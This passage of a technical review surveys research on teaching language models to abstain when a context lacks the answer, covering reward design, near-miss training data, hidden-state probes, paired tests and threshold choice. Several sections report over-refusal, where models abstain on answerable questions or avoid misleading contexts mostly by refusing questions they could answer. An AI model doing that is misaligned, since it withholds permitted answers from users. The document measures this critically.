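Reinforcement learning needs the same balance, but it depends on the rewards as well as the data. *Abstain-R1* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 30 percent unanswerable questions and 70 percent answerable ones. The model generated several responses to each question, and training favored the higher-scoring ones. On an answerable question, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer scored 0 and abstaining scored -1. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scored 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. Both kinds of response could also score a point for correct formatting.

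Let $p$ be the probability that a question is answerable, $a$ the chance that the model answers it correctly if it is, $R$ the reward for abstaining correctly and $\lambda$ the penalty for abstaining by mistake. Answering earns $pa$ on average and abstaining earns $(1-p)R-p\lambda$. The model therefore earns more by abstaining when

$$p<\frac{R}{R+a+\lambda}.$$

With $R=1$ and $a=0.6$, abstaining pays whenever $p$ is below 0.625 if there is no penalty, but only below about 0.385 if the penalty is 1. Without a penalty, a model with a moderate chance of answering correctly can earn more by abstaining even on questions that are probably answerable. The experiments show this effect:

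| Penalty for mistaken abstention | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The penalty doesn't remove the topic-match shortcut. If every insufficient context were a random passage, a model using the shortcut would still earn the reward for abstaining. In *GRACE*, the shortcut's success would have depended on how closely the distractors resembled real evidence. One unanswerable problem in *Abstain-R1* asks for $x^2+y$ but gives no information about $y$. It is still recognizably a mathematics problem, so a model has to notice the missing value.

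Asking the model to explain why it abstained helps show whether it noticed what was missing. A version without an initial round of supervised fine-tuning abstained on 65.1 percent of unanswerable questions but correctly said what was missing on only 8.5 percent. The full model abstained at a similar rate, 68.1 percent, but gave a correct explanation on 55.1 percent. In DPO pairs, the chosen response could therefore be an abstention that names the missing fact, such as "The passage gives the road opening but not the rail opening." This would work best with near-misses, because with a mismatched context the model could give a correct explanation, such as "The passage is about bread ovens," just by comparing topics.

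### The missing DPO experiment

None of these studies trains one model with DPO on mismatched contexts, another on near-misses, and then tests both models on both kinds. The experiment would be straightforward:

1. Take 2,000 questions with known answers and make one pair for each that favors answering from a sufficient context.
2. Add one pair per question that favors abstaining. Prepare four versions in which 0, 5, 50 or 100 percent of these pairs have near-miss contexts and the rest have mismatched ones.
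3. Keep the questions, the chosen and rejected responses, the number of passages and their approximate length the same in every version.
4. Train the same capable model on each version three times, with different random seeds.
5. Test all the trained models and the original on new questions with sufficient, mismatched and near-miss contexts. Use near-misses from a different source from those in training.

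If the responses are kept fixed, any difference would come from the contexts. A second experiment could sample rejected responses separately for each context, as someone building a dataset would in practice. With 500 near-misses in the test, the 95 percent margin of error for each trained model would be at most about 4.4 points, small enough to detect gaps like those in the fact-checking experiments.

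The version without near-misses would show whether easy negatives are enough to teach sufficiency, and the 5 percent version would help show how many near-misses a builder needs. Franzone and colleagues completed eight training runs of Ministral-8B in 12 hours on one graphics processor, so all twelve runs might take a day or two on similar hardware.

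## Reading sufficiency from a model's hidden states

Developers can also leave the model's weights alone and add a separate check. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which later layers build on. If the hidden states already encode whether the context is sufficient, a simple formula can turn them into a score, and the system can abstain when the score falls below a threshold. This avoids the kind of damage that Qiu and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned Qwen on placeholders. But developers still derive the formula from labeled examples, so the choice of negatives can matter too.

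### Two ways to compute a score

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained a logistic classifier on hidden states from the last layer. For a hidden state $h$, it estimates

$$p(\text{sufficient}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimize log loss on labeled examples. The models they studied answered many unanswerable questions. The hidden states for those questions lay between the ones for answerable questions and the ones for questions that the models correctly declined. The models had apparently registered that something was missing, even though they answered.

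Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used the difference between class means instead of trained weights. If $h_i^{+}$ are the hidden states of $N$ sufficient examples and $h_j^{-}$ those of $M$ insufficient ones, the direction and the score are

$$d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i^{+}-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}h_j^{-},\qquad s(h)=\frac{d\cdot h}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

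The system abstains when $s(h)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. Lavi and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign. They compute a direction for each layer and for several token positions, add each one to the model's hidden states in turn, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

They tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four datasets in which most negatives were near misses. For example, they replaced the paragraph that answered a real search question with a similar one from the same Wikipedia article. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the logistic classifier caught 87.0 percent of unanswerable questions for Llama and 86.4 percent for Gemma, while the direction caught 83.6 and 81.9 percent. On a new dataset, these rates fell by an average of 30.2 percent for the classifier and 7.4 percent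 for the direction.

That comparison makes the direction look somewhat better than it is, because it counts only unanswerable questions. On F1 averaged over both classes, the direction transferred better to three of the datasets, but the classifier transferred better to MuSiQue, by 8.4 to 12.2 points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also found that the performance of hidden-state classifiers varied widely on new datasets.

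Lavi and colleagues noticed that the direction usually still separated the two classes on a new dataset, but the best threshold had changed. After they reset the threshold with labeled examples from the new dataset, performance was on average only 2.6 percent below that of a direction fitted to that dataset.

### What a threshold can and cannot repair

Resetting the threshold works if sufficient contexts score higher than insufficient ones and only the cutoff is in the wrong place. This ordering is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sufficient example scores above a randomly chosen insufficient one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

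The earlier invented model, with nine topic features and one sufficiency feature, shows how the choice of negatives affects both the ranking and the threshold. All ten features are $+1$ on sufficient contexts and $-1$ on mismatched ones, so the difference between the class means weights them equally. With near-misses as negatives, the nine topic features have the same mean in both classes, so only the sufficiency feature gets a nonzero weight. The table gives the scores with each nonzero weight set to 1. It assumes that three topic features fail to detect the topic in the second row because of its unusual wording.

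| Context for the Harlow question | Correct response | Score, mismatched negatives | Score, near-miss negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road opening 1931, rail opening 1934 | Answer | 10 | 1 |
| "Locomotives first crossed the Harlow span in 1934" | Answer | 4 | 1 |
| Road opening 1931, rail deck by J. Pell | Abstain | 8 | −1 |
| Bread ovens | Abstain | −10 | −1 |

With mismatched negatives and a threshold of 0, the system answers the near-miss. Raising the threshold to 9 corrects this, but then the system abstains on the passage about locomotives. No threshold gets both right, because the near-miss scores 8 and the sufficient passage scores 4. Converting the scores to probabilities with any strictly increasing function $g$ doesn't help either, because $g(s_1)>g(s_2)$ exactly when $s_1>s_2$, which leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged.

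Without the locomotive passage, the ranking would be perfect and a new threshold would be enough. A builder can use a few near-misses to set the threshold, but may also need near-misses in the fitting data to get the ranking right.

### Training the judgment in or reading it out

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) compared a mean-difference direction with two ways of training a model to judge sufficiency. One was LoRA, and the other was an activation edit, a small trained network that changes the hidden states at three layers while the original weights stay fixed. They also asked the unchanged model whether the passage contained enough information.

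They used SQuAD 2.0, two versions of MuSiQue, and RepLiQA, a dataset of questions about invented documents. Half of the examples in each dataset lacked enough information to answer the question. The table shows how often each method judged sufficiency correctly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Same dataset | New dataset | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% | none |
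| Mean-difference direction | 82.5% | 80.2% | −2.3 |
| Activation edit | 84.2% | 67.8% | −16.4 |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% | about −22 |

Both trained methods did better than the direction on the dataset they were trained on, but worse than asking the model on a new one. The same pattern appeared in Mistral 7B and two smaller Qwen models, where the direction lost 2.1 to 3.4 points and the trained methods lost 13.5 to 24.6. On two of those three models, though, LoRA still scored 2 to 3 points higher than asking the model.

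Luo and colleagues gave the direction an advantage in this comparison by resetting its threshold on each new dataset to the median score there, while keeping the trained methods' original decision rules. The median needs no labels, but it works as a threshold only because exactly half of the examples were insufficient, and developers seldom know that share in advance. In a related experiment with a model trained to abstain, they found that a new threshold recovered 6 to 8 points of accuracy on new datasets, most of what the model had lost. Some of the 16- and 22-point drops may therefore come from misplaced thresholds rather than worse judgment of sufficiency.

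The direction's advantage over asking is also uneven. On SQuAD 2.0, both were right 85.6 percent of the time, so reading the hidden states did not improve accuracy. The largest gains were on MuSiQue, where asking was right only 53.5 to 58.9 percent of the time. Asking has a threshold too, since the model picks the more probable of two replies, and that threshold may be badly placed for multi-step questions.

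### Directions fitted on mismatched contexts

Luo and colleagues also fitted directions on mismatched contexts, using two multiple-choice datasets. In αNLI, the model chooses the better explanation for a pair of observations, and in HellaSwag it chooses the more plausible continuation of a text. They made insufficient examples by replacing the context with unrelated text. The table compares the AUROC of these directions on the near-misses in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue with the AUROC of directions fitted on those near-misses.

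| Direction fitted on | SQuAD 2.0, Qwen 1.5B | SQuAD 2.0, Qwen 7B | MuSiQue, Qwen 1.5B | MuSiQue, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI, unrelated text | 0.648 | 0.805 | 0.677 | 0.766 |
| HellaSwag, unrelated text | 0.648 | 0.930 | 0.657 | 0.808 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.863 | 0.932 | 0.817 | 0.815 |
| MuSiQue | 0.865 | 0.916 | 0.832 | 0.850 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the HellaSwag direction ranked SQuAD 2.0's near-misses almost as well as a direction fitted on SQuAD 2.0 itself. This is good evidence for the objection that a pretrained model may already distinguish sufficiency from topic. The result did not hold in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the αNLI direction did much worse than the HellaSwag direction, so even there the outcome depended on which easy data the researchers used. Each result comes from a single fit.

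In a harder test, Luo and colleagues either replaced a whole RepLiQA document or deleted only the sentence with the answer. The αNLI direction separated original documents from replaced ones with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. When only the answer sentence was missing, the AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.68 at every model size, not far above chance. A direction that mostly measured topic match would produce this pattern.

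Some documents may have supported the answer even after the deletion, which would lower even a perfect detector's score. αNLI's short observations are also very different from RepLiQA's documents. But the questions were the same with and without the answer sentence, so their wording couldn't reveal the label, as it largely does in the original RepLiQA. Luo and colleagues dropped both sets as benchmarks because neither could distinguish the systems they were comparing. The contrast between the two sets is one of the paper's more useful results for abstention data.

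### Keeping or deleting the passages in negatives

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the negatives on hidden-state classifiers more directly. They fitted one classifier on negatives with SQuAD 2.0's original near-miss passages and another on negatives with those passages deleted, leaving a blank in the prompt. One near-miss paired a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. Both classifiers used the same questions, labels, sufficient examples and language model. The researchers then converted both classifiers' scores to probabilities using the same labeled examples, with all passages in place.

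They tested the classifiers on 1,312 questions from 164 new articles. The Brier loss in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label (0 or 1), so lower is better.

| Model | Passages in negatives | AUROC | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Kept | 0.947 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Deleted | 0.923 | 0.106 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Kept | 0.934 | 0.099 |
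| Gemma 2 9B | Deleted | 0.904 | 0.121 |

With the passages kept, the classifier ranked 5.3 percent of sufficient–insufficient pairs in the wrong order for Qwen and 6.6 percent for Gemma. Deleting the passages raised these error rates to 7.7 and 9.6 percent, an increase of about 45 percent for both models. Changing the classifier's threshold could not remove these errors.

An AUROC of 0.923 is still high for a classifier whose negatives contained no passages at all. But the researchers had used near-misses to choose the layer and calibrate the probabilities. In preliminary tests across several layers, classifiers fitted on blanks scored 0.998 to 1.000 against other blanks, but 0.534 to 0.924 against near-misses. At the early layers the researchers tried first, they separated blanks from passages perfectly but did no better than chance on near-misses. A builder who validated only on blanks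 could easily have picked one of those layers.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on placeholders, and the harm looks far greater, with an F1 of 0.054 on near-misses. The two results are hard to compare because F1 depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. Fine-tuning may have destroyed the model's ability to rank near-misses below sufficient contexts, or it may only have moved the point at which the model abstains. Measuring AUROC on the fine-tuned model would help distinguish these two possibilities.

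Deleting a passage removes the near-miss's content, but it also shortens the input and leaves no text in the passage's place. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the better classifier learned to spot a mismatch between the question and the passage. The experiment also didn't include random passages, which would be closer to the mismatched contexts in most abstention data.

Zhang and colleagues controlled for length more closely in a smaller test. They took short scenarios from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, and added a sentence that either answered the question or was irrelevant, with the same number of tokens. A Qwen classifier whose training negatives had no added sentence ranked the two versions of every scenario correctly, but its accuracy averaged over the two classes was only 63.8 percent. A new threshold raised this to 89.8 percent. A classifier trained with irrelevant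 sentences in the negatives reached about 97 percent after the same adjustment. For Gemma, the equivalent gain was only about 2 points, which could be chance. Individual words in the scenarios were also almost enough to predict the labels, so the test is better evidence about thresholds than about understanding.

### Results in favor of deleted passages

Keeping the passages did not always help. Zhang and colleagues also combined each classifier's score with the model's probability for the abstention reply, then compared Brier losses with the passages kept and deleted, across two layers, two fitting methods, two models and two datasets. The logistic classifiers did better with the passages kept in seven of eight comparisons, all except Qwen's final layer on SQuAD 2.0, where deleting them lowered the loss by 0.0008. Mean-difference directions did better with the passages deleted in five of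 eight comparisons, though never by more than 0.004.

The advantage of near-misses therefore depends on how the builder fits the score, and is weakest for the method that Luo and colleagues recommend. The cause is unclear, partly because the two methods also scaled the hidden states differently.

A better ranking also doesn't guarantee fewer unsupported answers. In another experiment, each model wrote one answer to each of 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 questions, and the classifier either kept it or replaced it with an abstention. The researchers chose each threshold to maximize F1 on a small separate set. The table shows how many answers the classifier rejected.

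| Model | Passages in negatives | Answers rejected on unanswerable questions | Exactly correct answers rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Kept | 762 | 558 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Deleted | 864 | 1,060 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Kept | 1,159 | 157 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Deleted | 1,450 | 587 | 76.9 |

Keeping the passages saved 502 correct answers for Qwen but let through 102 more answers to unanswerable questions. For Gemma, it saved 430 and let through 291 more. At these thresholds, a developer who considered an unsupported answer more than about 1.5 times as bad as a lost correct one would prefer the Gemma classifier fitted on blanks, though a stricter threshold on the other classifier might be better still. When the researchers chose thresholds to limit answers to unanswerable questions, keeping the passages again gave a higher F1 for both models.

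The benefit over using no classifier also varied by model. With the better classifier, Gemma's F1 rose from 70.7 to 78.9, while Qwen's rose only from 81.5 to 82.7, a gain that could be due to chance. Qwen did worse with the classifier fitted on blanks than with no classifier.

### Whether the model uses the signal

These results make it likely that capable models represent something close to sufficiency before any abstention training. On the new SQuAD 2.0 articles, classifiers using only word frequencies or word counts were barely better than chance, so the hidden states must contain information beyond these cues. The signal is weaker for multi-step questions, where the best direction in Luo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.850.

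*Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden states encode. Even if the hidden states do encode the information, the model may rely on something else to determine its reply. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar separation between a model's accuracy and its stated confidence, which lay along nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden states.

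Lavi and colleagues tested whether their direction had a causal effect by adding it to the hidden states or subtracting it. Pushing strongly towards "unanswerable" made the models abstain on 96.8 percent of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2 percent of answerable ones. The direction clearly affects abstention, but the researchers had selected it for that effect, and a direction representing a general tendency to abstain would act the same way as one representing a judgment about the passage. Pushing the other way reduced abstention to 2.0 percent on answerable questions and 19.4 percent on unanswerable ones. The remaining difference suggests that the models also had other information about sufficiency.

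Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how models turn such information into a decision. They subtracted the score of the most likely word for starting an abstention from that of the most likely word for starting an answer, using the model's scores just before the reply began. Across ten models and three datasets, this margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it favored answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

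They then trained a gate for each component of the network to find those that affected the margin, typically about 5 percent of the total. Components that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promoted abstention tended to be in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Removing the components that promoted answering lowered the AUROC by 0.17, while removing those that promoted abstention lowered it by only 0.03. The components that promote answering therefore seem to carry much of the information about whether the model should answer.

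A separate check can use this information even when the model doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the outputs of these components to decide when to abstain. The network raised accuracy by 12.2 points over the model's own margin and cut over-refusal from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. Without further training, it also beat the margin on two new datasets for all ten models.

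## Testing whether abstention depends on sufficiency

A single abstention score can hide the fact that a model is following the topic-match rule, because the score depends on the mix of contexts in the test. Suppose model A abstains on 98 percent of random contexts and 1.1 percent of near-misses, the rates Abdumalikov and colleagues measured for T5-XL. A hypothetical model B abstains on 90 percent of random contexts and 85 percent of near-misses. The table gives each model's overall abstention score on two tests that contain only insufficient contexts.

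| Contexts in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% random, 10% near-miss | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| 10% random, 90% near-miss | 10.8% | 85.5% |

The models score about the same on the first test, and model A would score higher if random contexts made up more than about 91 percent of it. A model that always abstained would score 100 percent on both tests, since neither includes a sufficient context.

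### Abstention by kind of context

The first test therefore measures abstention separately on sufficient, near-miss and mismatched contexts, using the same questions and prompt for all three. With 400 contexts of each kind, the 95 percent margin of error for each abstention rate is at most 4.9 percentage points.

| Sufficient | Near-miss | Mismatched | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom abstains | Usually abstains | Usually abstains | Judges sufficiency, or uses a subtler shortcut |
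| Seldom abstains | Seldom abstains | Usually abstains | Topic-match rule |
| Often abstains | Usually abstains | Usually abstains | General reluctance to answer |
| Seldom abstains | Seldom abstains | Seldom abstains | Has not learned to abstain |

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, ran a test of this kind on Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, without training any of them. The 1,000 questions came in equal numbers from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that mostly need one passage. Each context had five passages:

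- **Supportive:** only labeled supporting passages, repeated to fill the five places.
- **Degraded:** three places for supporting passages and two for near-misses.
- **Missing:** five near-misses, which were the search system's top results after removing supporting passages and any passage with the answer's wording.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage with a wrong name, date or number in place of the answer, plus four near-misses.

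When instructed to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1 percent of the questions with missing contexts. The instruction also lowered their answer rate on questions with supportive contexts from 91.7 to 79.3 percent. Slightly more than half of the lost answers had been wrong.

The model answered far more often when the context was misleading. Setiawan compared five methods, two of which checked the model's answer against a second answer it gave from memory. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly when given a supportive context and the plain abstention instruction.

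| Method | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Abstained, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Reasoning about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Comparing the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Checking the passages against the memory answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading context as a failure. But under Joren and colleagues' definition, a passage that plainly states a wrong answer is still sufficient. With the plain instruction, 63 percent of the answers repeated the planted error, as a system that answers only from its documents should. About a third gave neither the planted answer nor the correct one, which is a failure by either standard.

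The HotpotQA results are more informative about sufficiency. These questions normally need two supporting passages, but the misleading contexts contained only one, so most of them were probably insufficient as well as false. With the plain instruction, the models answered an average of 20 percent of the questions when given these contexts, and less than 1 percent when given five retrieved near-misses. Models seem to find it much harder to abstain when the context contains half of a chain of facts and a suitable name than when its passages merely resemble the question. The missing passage may also explain why the models abstained more on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions. Setiawan attributes this difference to the swapped name disturbing the chain.

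### Matched pairs scored jointly

Separate rates don't show whether a model changes its behavior when the context changes. Let $a$ be the share of sufficient contexts that a model answers, $b$ the share of insufficient contexts on which it abstains, and $J$ the share of questions for which it does both. Then

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\le J\le\min(a,b).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, $J$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. A model that ignored the passages and picked half of the questions to answer would score 0.

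Measuring $J$ requires a sufficient and an insufficient context for each question. Majmudar and Filatova point out that in many benchmarks, the unanswerable items have no answerable counterparts. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built paired contexts for the PFaithBench benchmark. For multi-hop questions, they replaced one supporting fact with an irrelevant one. For the rest, a language model removed or blurred the key information, and two postgraduate students checked the results and kept 76 to 79 percent.

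They tested 39 open models, counting reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. Their averages over four subsets imply the following division of outcomes.

| Model | Answers only when sufficient ($J$) | Answers both | Abstains on both | Answers only when insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 46.2% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 41.7% | 9.9% | 46.1% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.9% | 22.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
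| Qwen3.6 27B, no reasoning | 66.3% | 27.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | 41.7% | 56.2% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 74.7% | 16.6% | 8.0% | 0.7% |

Llama and Olmo have similar joint scores, but Llama often answers with both contexts, while Olmo often abstains with both. The Qwen3.5 model has the best joint score of the 39 models. Its score falls to 64.4 percent if its answer with the sufficient context must also be correct.

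Joint scoring can also reveal a shortcut that an ordinary test set would not reveal. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning on sufficient contexts from multi-hop questions and insufficient contexts from single-hop ones. On new contexts of the same two kinds, the model abstained on 98.6 percent of the insufficient ones and over-refused on 2.6 percent of the sufficient ones. When the pairing was reversed, it answered 63.4 percent of the insufficient multi-hop contexts and abstained on 61.7 percent of the sufficient single-hop ones. It had apparently learned to recognize the type of question. Training on both a sufficient and an insufficient context for each question raised the model's joint score from 37.7 percent before training to 71.5 percent on multi-hop pairs, and from 49.9 to 79.1 percent on single-hop pairs.

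A model might abstain on any text that looks edited, so the pairs also need control deletions, which remove facts that the question doesn't need. *SELD* (2026), which studied evidence lost when software compresses a context, used such controls. In its development data, the answer stayed the same after both the key deletion and the control deletion in 63 to 78 percent of cases where the answers were readable. On MuSiQue, a model sometimes gave the same correct answer with the original context and with one that made the question unanswerable. This happened for 18.3 to 22.4 percent of the questions that it answered correctly with the first context and in usable form with the second. A tester who scored only correctness would count these answers as successes, even though the context no longer supported them.

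### Partial-input tests

A high score is weak evidence that a model judges sufficiency if the test's labels are easy to guess without doing so. Testers can check for this by training a classifier on only part of the input, such as the question alone or the number of words.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 1,280 questions from RepLiQA, a dataset of questions about invented documents. Of these, 1,020 were answerable, so a classifier that always predicted "answerable" would be right 79.7 percent of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, would be only 50 percent. The table compares simple text classifiers on RepLiQA and SQuAD 2.0.

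| Classifier's input | RepLiQA: AUROC | RepLiQA: balanced accuracy | SQuAD 2.0: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the question | 0.982 | 90.5% | 54.3% |
| Numbers of words in question and passage | 0.986 | 95.3% | 52.7% |
| Words of question and passage | not reported | not reported | 50.6% |

On RepLiQA, the question alone is usually enough to predict whether the document answers it. Two word counts predicted this with better balanced accuracy than classifiers trained on the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B (91.6 percent) and Gemma 2 9B (86.8 percent). A model could therefore do well on RepLiQA without comparing the question with the document. SQuAD 2.0 is a better test in this respect, since the same classifiers did little better than guessing.

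This problem was not visible in one model's overall loss. On the whole RepLiQA sample, the Qwen classifier had a lower Brier loss than the word counts, 0.028 against 0.041, because four-fifths of the questions were answerable. On the unanswerable questions alone, its loss was about twice that of the word counts, 0.098 against 0.050.

Partial-input tests can also miss easy negatives. Suppose a test set uses every question and every passage twice, once in their proper pairing and once in a random one. Neither the question nor the passage alone predicts the label, but the topic-match rule still gets every example right because it depends on the relation between them. A classifier that adds up evidence from individual words can miss this relation even if it reads both texts. The tester should therefore also measure how much the question and passage overlap in wording. If that overlap predicts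 the labels well, the test set needs closer near-misses, or sufficient passages that use different words from the question.

### Transfer to an unseen kind of near-miss

A model can pass these tests by learning to recognize how the builder made the near-misses. To detect this, the tester reserves one method of making near-misses for testing only. For example, a model trained on retrieved near-misses could be tested on passages with a single fact removed.

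A low score on the new kind could also mean that it is simply harder, so the tester needs two reference points. One is the model before abstention training and the other is a copy trained on the new kind. Let $r_0$ be the first model's abstention rate on the new near-misses, $r_1$ the copy's rate, and $r$ the rate of the model under test. The share of the possible gain that transferred is

$$\frac{r-r_0}{r_1-r_0}.$$

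If the rates are 50, 85 and 55 percent, only a seventh of the gain transferred. The comparison is fair only if the models over-refuse at similar rates, since a model that refuses too often in general would also have a high $r$.

Testing on new questions is not enough to show that abstention depends on sufficiency. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama on matched pairs, its joint score also rose from 51.0 to 80.4 percent on a question set outside the training data. But a language model had removed facts or made them vaguer in both sets, so part of the gain could come from Llama recognizing that kind of rewriting.

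How often models abstain can differ greatly between two kinds of near-miss. Two of the models Setiawan tested also appear in PFaithBench, and the prompts in both studies included instructions to abstain when the context was insufficient. The table shows how often these two models answered anyway.

| Model | Retrieved, Natural Questions | Edited, single-hop | Retrieved, HotpotQA | Edited, multi-hop |
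|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.9% | 56.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% | 38.7% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the contexts, since an edited context keeps most of the original evidence, while Setiawan replaced all of the supporting passages. The prompts also differed. Setiawan's required the model to choose between "answer" and "abstain" before answering, which may have encouraged abstention, and his models abstained on about a fifth of the supportive contexts. Testing both kinds of near-miss with the same prompt would separate these causes. Until then, neither set of figures can be assumed to represent near-misses in general, which is a good reason to report each construction separately, as Qiu and colleagues did.

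### Over-refusal on sufficient contexts

The last test measures how often the model abstains when the context is sufficient. It should cover passages that state the answer directly, passages that support it indirectly, supporting passages mixed with near-misses, and passages with only unneeded sentences removed. A separate abstention rate for each would show which kind of sufficient context the model tends to reject.

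Abstaining on a sufficient context is reasonable when the model would have answered wrongly, so Setiawan measured over-refusal only on questions that each model could answer correctly with a supportive context. Under the plain instruction, the models abstained on 8.7 percent of these questions when two near-misses replaced repeated supporting passages. Comparing the answer with one from memory raised the rate to 55.7 percent, so that method avoided misleading contexts largely by abstaining on questions the models could answer correctly.

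The same adjustment helps in the other direction. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an AI agent should carry out with versions on which it should abstain. It also reports how often a model abstains when it has completed the paired task, so that a model doesn't get credit for abstaining from a task it couldn't do.

Models that over-refuse more often tend to miss fewer cases where they should abstain. Across the models in Muhamed and colleagues' single-passage benchmark, the correlation between over-refusal and missed abstentions was −0.78. Comparing two models only at their default levels of caution can therefore be misleading, and it is better to compare them over a range of thresholds.

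### Coverage, risk and the choice of threshold

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers $A$ of $N$ questions and $E$ of its answers are wrong, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{A}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E}{A}.$$

If a system must answer from its documents, an answer it gives when those documents are insufficient counts as wrong, even if it happens to be true. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. If the system's confidence is informative, raising the threshold also lowers selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answers.

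The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer would be correct and supported, $C_w$ the cost of a wrong answer, and $C_a$ the cost of abstaining when the answer would have been right. Answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_w$, and abstaining has an expected cost of $pC_a$. The system should therefore answer when

$$p>\frac{C_w}{C_w+C_a}.$$

If a wrong answer is as bad as a needless abstention, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. The next table applies three thresholds to 1,000 questions for an invented system. The last three columns give the total penalty, counting each needless abstention as 1.

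| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers | Needless abstentions | Cost if wrong = 1 | Cost if wrong = 3 | Cost if wrong = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 14.8% | 118 | 40 | **158** | 394 | 1,102 |
| 0.7 | 65% | 8.9% | 58 | 130 | 188 | **304** | 652 |
| 0.9 | 45% | 4.0% | 18 | 290 | 308 | 344 | **452** |

The formula requires probabilities that match real frequencies, and many models' stated confidence doesn't match them. A developer can instead try several thresholds on labeled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost, as in the table. The examples should have the same mix of contexts as real use. If half of the contexts in a test are sufficient, a score might correspond to an 80 percent chance of sufficiency, or odds of 4 to 1. If 90 percent are sufficient in real use, the odds for that score should be corrected to 36 to 1, or about 97 percent.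 This correction works only if the kinds of insufficient context stay the same. For example, a threshold set on mismatched contexts could still let through most near-misses.

Limiting how often a system answers unanswerable questions, without considering how many correct answers it discards, can lower its overall performance. In one experiment, Zhang, Liu and colleagues set a threshold so that the system kept answers to at most 5 percent of the unanswerable questions in a small calibration set. On the SQuAD 2.0 development set, the system discarded 3,078 of Gemma's exactly correct answers and had an F1 of 60.2, compared with 70.7 for Gemma without a filter.

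Stating a scoring rule may not be enough to make a model follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested 11 open models on stated scoring rules. With a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct one earns, ten of the models scored below zero on average, although the intervals for four of them included zero. Always abstaining would have scored zero. All 11 models scored above zero when the threshold was applied to their own estimates of how likely their answers were to be true, so applying a threshold separately is probably safer than instructing the model to follow one.

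### Where current models stand

Benchmarks make questions unanswerable in such different ways that their scores don't form a single ranking. On the edited contexts that Muhamed and colleagues built in 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 73.0 percent with single passages but 36.1 percent with several documents, and DeepSeek-R1 did best in the multi-document setting.

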